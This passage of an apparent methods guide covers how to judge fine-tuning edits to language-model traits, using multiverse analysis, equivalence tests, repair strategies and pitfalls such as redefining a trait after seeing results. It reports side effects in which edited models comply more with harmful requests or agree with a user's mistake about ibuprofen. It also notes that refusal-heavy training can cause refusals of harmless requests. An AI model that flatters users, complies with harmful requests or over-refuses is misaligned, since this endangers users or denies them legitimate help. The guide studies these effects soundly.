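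A developer can treat the definition of the trait as an analysis choice and score the edit under each defensible definition, but she shouldn't average the results. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) simulated a study of whether inflammation causes depression, with a true effect of 0.20. When they ran 1,216 combinations of analysis choices without asking whether each made sense, the median effect was 0.01, because the poorly justified analyses far outnumbered the good ones. Dropping the poorly justified ones left 12 analyses, which they divided into two sets of six because the sets rested on rival theories of what causes what.

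Rival definitions of cooperation need the same separation because they are answers to different questions. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) follows this advice in a reanalysis of political texts, using separate graphs for two statistical models that estimate different quantities. An average over the definitions would count the 0.84 rise as partly a success and partly a failure.

Within each definition, she can try every combination of the choices that shouldn't matter. For example, two equally good judge models and three cutoffs for how much evidence an answer must contain would give 18 results across three definitions. She could then report that compliance with harmful requests rose by more than her limit in all 18, and that the rise counts as generalization only in the six that define cooperation as going along with requests. Subtracting drift, however, changes the question from what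 the edit did to what the target trait contributed, so she should report results with and without it separately.

Scoring choices can greatly change a result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of a model's text, and the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 23 to 57 percent on the same outputs.

The developer must also decide which definitions to include. Short and colleagues call an analysis defensible if a researcher could justify it to reviewers as the only one. A definition invented to count helping with revenge as a success would fail this test. Longer lists aren't safer. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that AI tools could make it easier to generate many results and pick a favourite. Three or four definitions are probably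 enough for most traits, provided she writes them down before she sees any scores.

### Supporting a claim that nothing changed

The developer will also want to report which traits the edit left alone. A common mistake is to conclude that a trait didn't change because a test found no statistically significant difference. With few enough test questions, the test will miss even a large change.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer names a margin, such as 5 points on the judge's 100-point scale, and tests whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of 5 or more. This is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* calls the margin the smallest effect size of interest.

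| Measured change | 90 percent interval | Conclusion with a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 to +2 | No change that matters |
| +2 | +1 to +3 | A real change, too small to matter |
| +4 | −1 to +9 | Undecided; she needs more questions |
| +12 | +8 to +16 | A change that matters |

Singh gives a formula for how many questions such a test needs. If the true change is zero, and she wants an 80 percent chance of passing, the number is

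n = [(1.645 + 0.842) · sd / m]²

where m is the margin and sd is the standard deviation of the change from question to question. If sd is 20 points, a margin of 5 needs 99 questions and a margin of 2.5 needs 396. Hunter and colleagues' minimum of 100 questions per trait would therefore support claims of no change only with a fairly wide margin. If she wants to say that five traits all stayed the same, and each test has an independent 80 percent chance of passing, all five will pass only about a third of the time. She should plan for more questions than the formula gives.

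She also needs to choose the margin in advance, because it can decide the result. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers repeated a fairness audit of one version of GPT-4.1 after a year and checked whether nine measured differences between groups had stayed the same. Five passed with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, but none passed with a margin of 0.10. A developer who forgot to choose a margin can report the smallest one her data support, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). For a change of 1 point with a standard error of 2, that is 1 + 1.645 × 2, or about 4.3 points. Readers can then decide whether a change of that size matters to them.

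Researchers rarely state a margin in advance. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of another model, performs as well as the original, and none came with one.

An unchanged average can also hide changes that cancel out. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. An assistant could become kinder to grieving users and colder to people with tax problems while its average care score stays the same. The developer should also report how many individual answers changed noticeably.

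An equivalence test on one trained model applies only to that model. If the developer retrains with the same recipe, she needs to test the new model too. Singh compared two compression methods and found that, in five of eight comparisons, a different random sample of calibration data (the text used to tune the compression) could reverse which method looked better.

### Repairing the edit, and what each repair costs

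If the verdict is bad, the developer can split the trait and train only part of it rather than abandon it. Cooperation, for example, might divide into keeping agreements, sharing information, going along with requests, and weighing other people's interests. A company that wants its software agents to work well together could train the first two without training the agents to go along with requests. With this approach, the developer loses the benefits of the broader trait and has more definitions to write and test. Changing one part may also change the others, as in the steering experiments, where raising openness changed the other four Big Five traits.

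She can also add training examples at the boundary. In one, a colleague asks for help with a shared report and the model helps. In another, the same colleague asks for help sabotaging a rival's report, and the model declines but offers to help improve the colleague's own. Such pairs are slow to write because each needs two situations that look alike but call for different answers. Too many refusals may teach the model to refuse harmless requests. She also has to test on different kinds of boundary cases, or she will learn only that the model remembers the examples. The gain may be small. In the warmth experiments, one model trained on data that included firm replies to mistaken users resisted the user's opinion less than a tenth of the time.

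Limiting the trait to certain contexts is quicker. A developer could put the instruction to cooperate in the system prompt of the one product that needs it and leave the shared model unchanged. The trait will then be missing wherever she didn't foresee a need for it, and instructions can be too weak to shift some traits. Fine-tuning the model to show the trait only under a certain condition is riskier, because the trait can appear outside that condition, as happened with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

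For unwanted behaviour that is already in the training data, Hunter and colleagues point to inoculation prompting. The developer rewrites the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. This puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit, and other researchers found that the method reduced the spread of bad behaviour. It won't help with side effects that nobody noticed in the data, because the developer has to know which behaviour to ask for. The model may also still misbehave when a user asks it to.

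None of these repairs will help much if the cause is drift. In that case she might train for fewer steps or mix in ordinary assistant answers, and accept a weaker edit. Any repair is a new edit, so she has to score the whole battery again.

### How verdicts go wrong

The easiest way to get a favorable verdict is to change the definition after seeing the results. Suppose the developer's definition of cooperation didn't mention obedience, and obedience turns out to be the largest side effect. If she then adds "responsiveness to requests" to the definition, that side effect counts as a success. Signs of this are a definition that she changed after the test date, or one whose newest entries match the traits that changed most. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends registering the analysis plan and the limits of the claim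 in advance. Researchers may depart from the plan, but they should explain why and still report the original analysis. A developer who honestly changes her mind about the definition can likewise explain why and report both verdicts.

A related mistake is to name the trait after whatever the edit did. For example, someone might train a model on a mixed set of answers, find that it has become blunt and confident, and announce a successful "candour" edit. The sign of this mistake is that nobody can name a result that would have counted as failure. Lin suggests starting with a plain label for the measured behaviour, such as "response-organization tendency", and using the name of a human trait only after showing that the measure works the same way in models and in people. By that standard, the developer should report a rise in "going along with requests" and not call it "cooperation" until she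 has that evidence.

People also excuse a side effect because humans show it too. Someone might say that warm people tell white lies, so a warm model will naturally agree with a patient's mistake about ibuprofen. That is a reason to expect the agreement, but it doesn't make the patient safer. People who argue this way usually stop at the human correlation and never mention whether anyone wants the change. For cooperation, they can't even cite the human pattern, because the forecast from human psychology had a rank correlation of −0.44 with the side effects that Hunter and colleagues measured, which is worse than no forecast.

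An author can also label every change she likes "generalization" and every change she dislikes "spillover." A sign of this is a table with no unwanted changes inside the trait and no welcome ones outside it. This can happen by chance in a short list, but with 24 traits it is more likely that she first decided which changes she wanted and then defined the trait to include only those.
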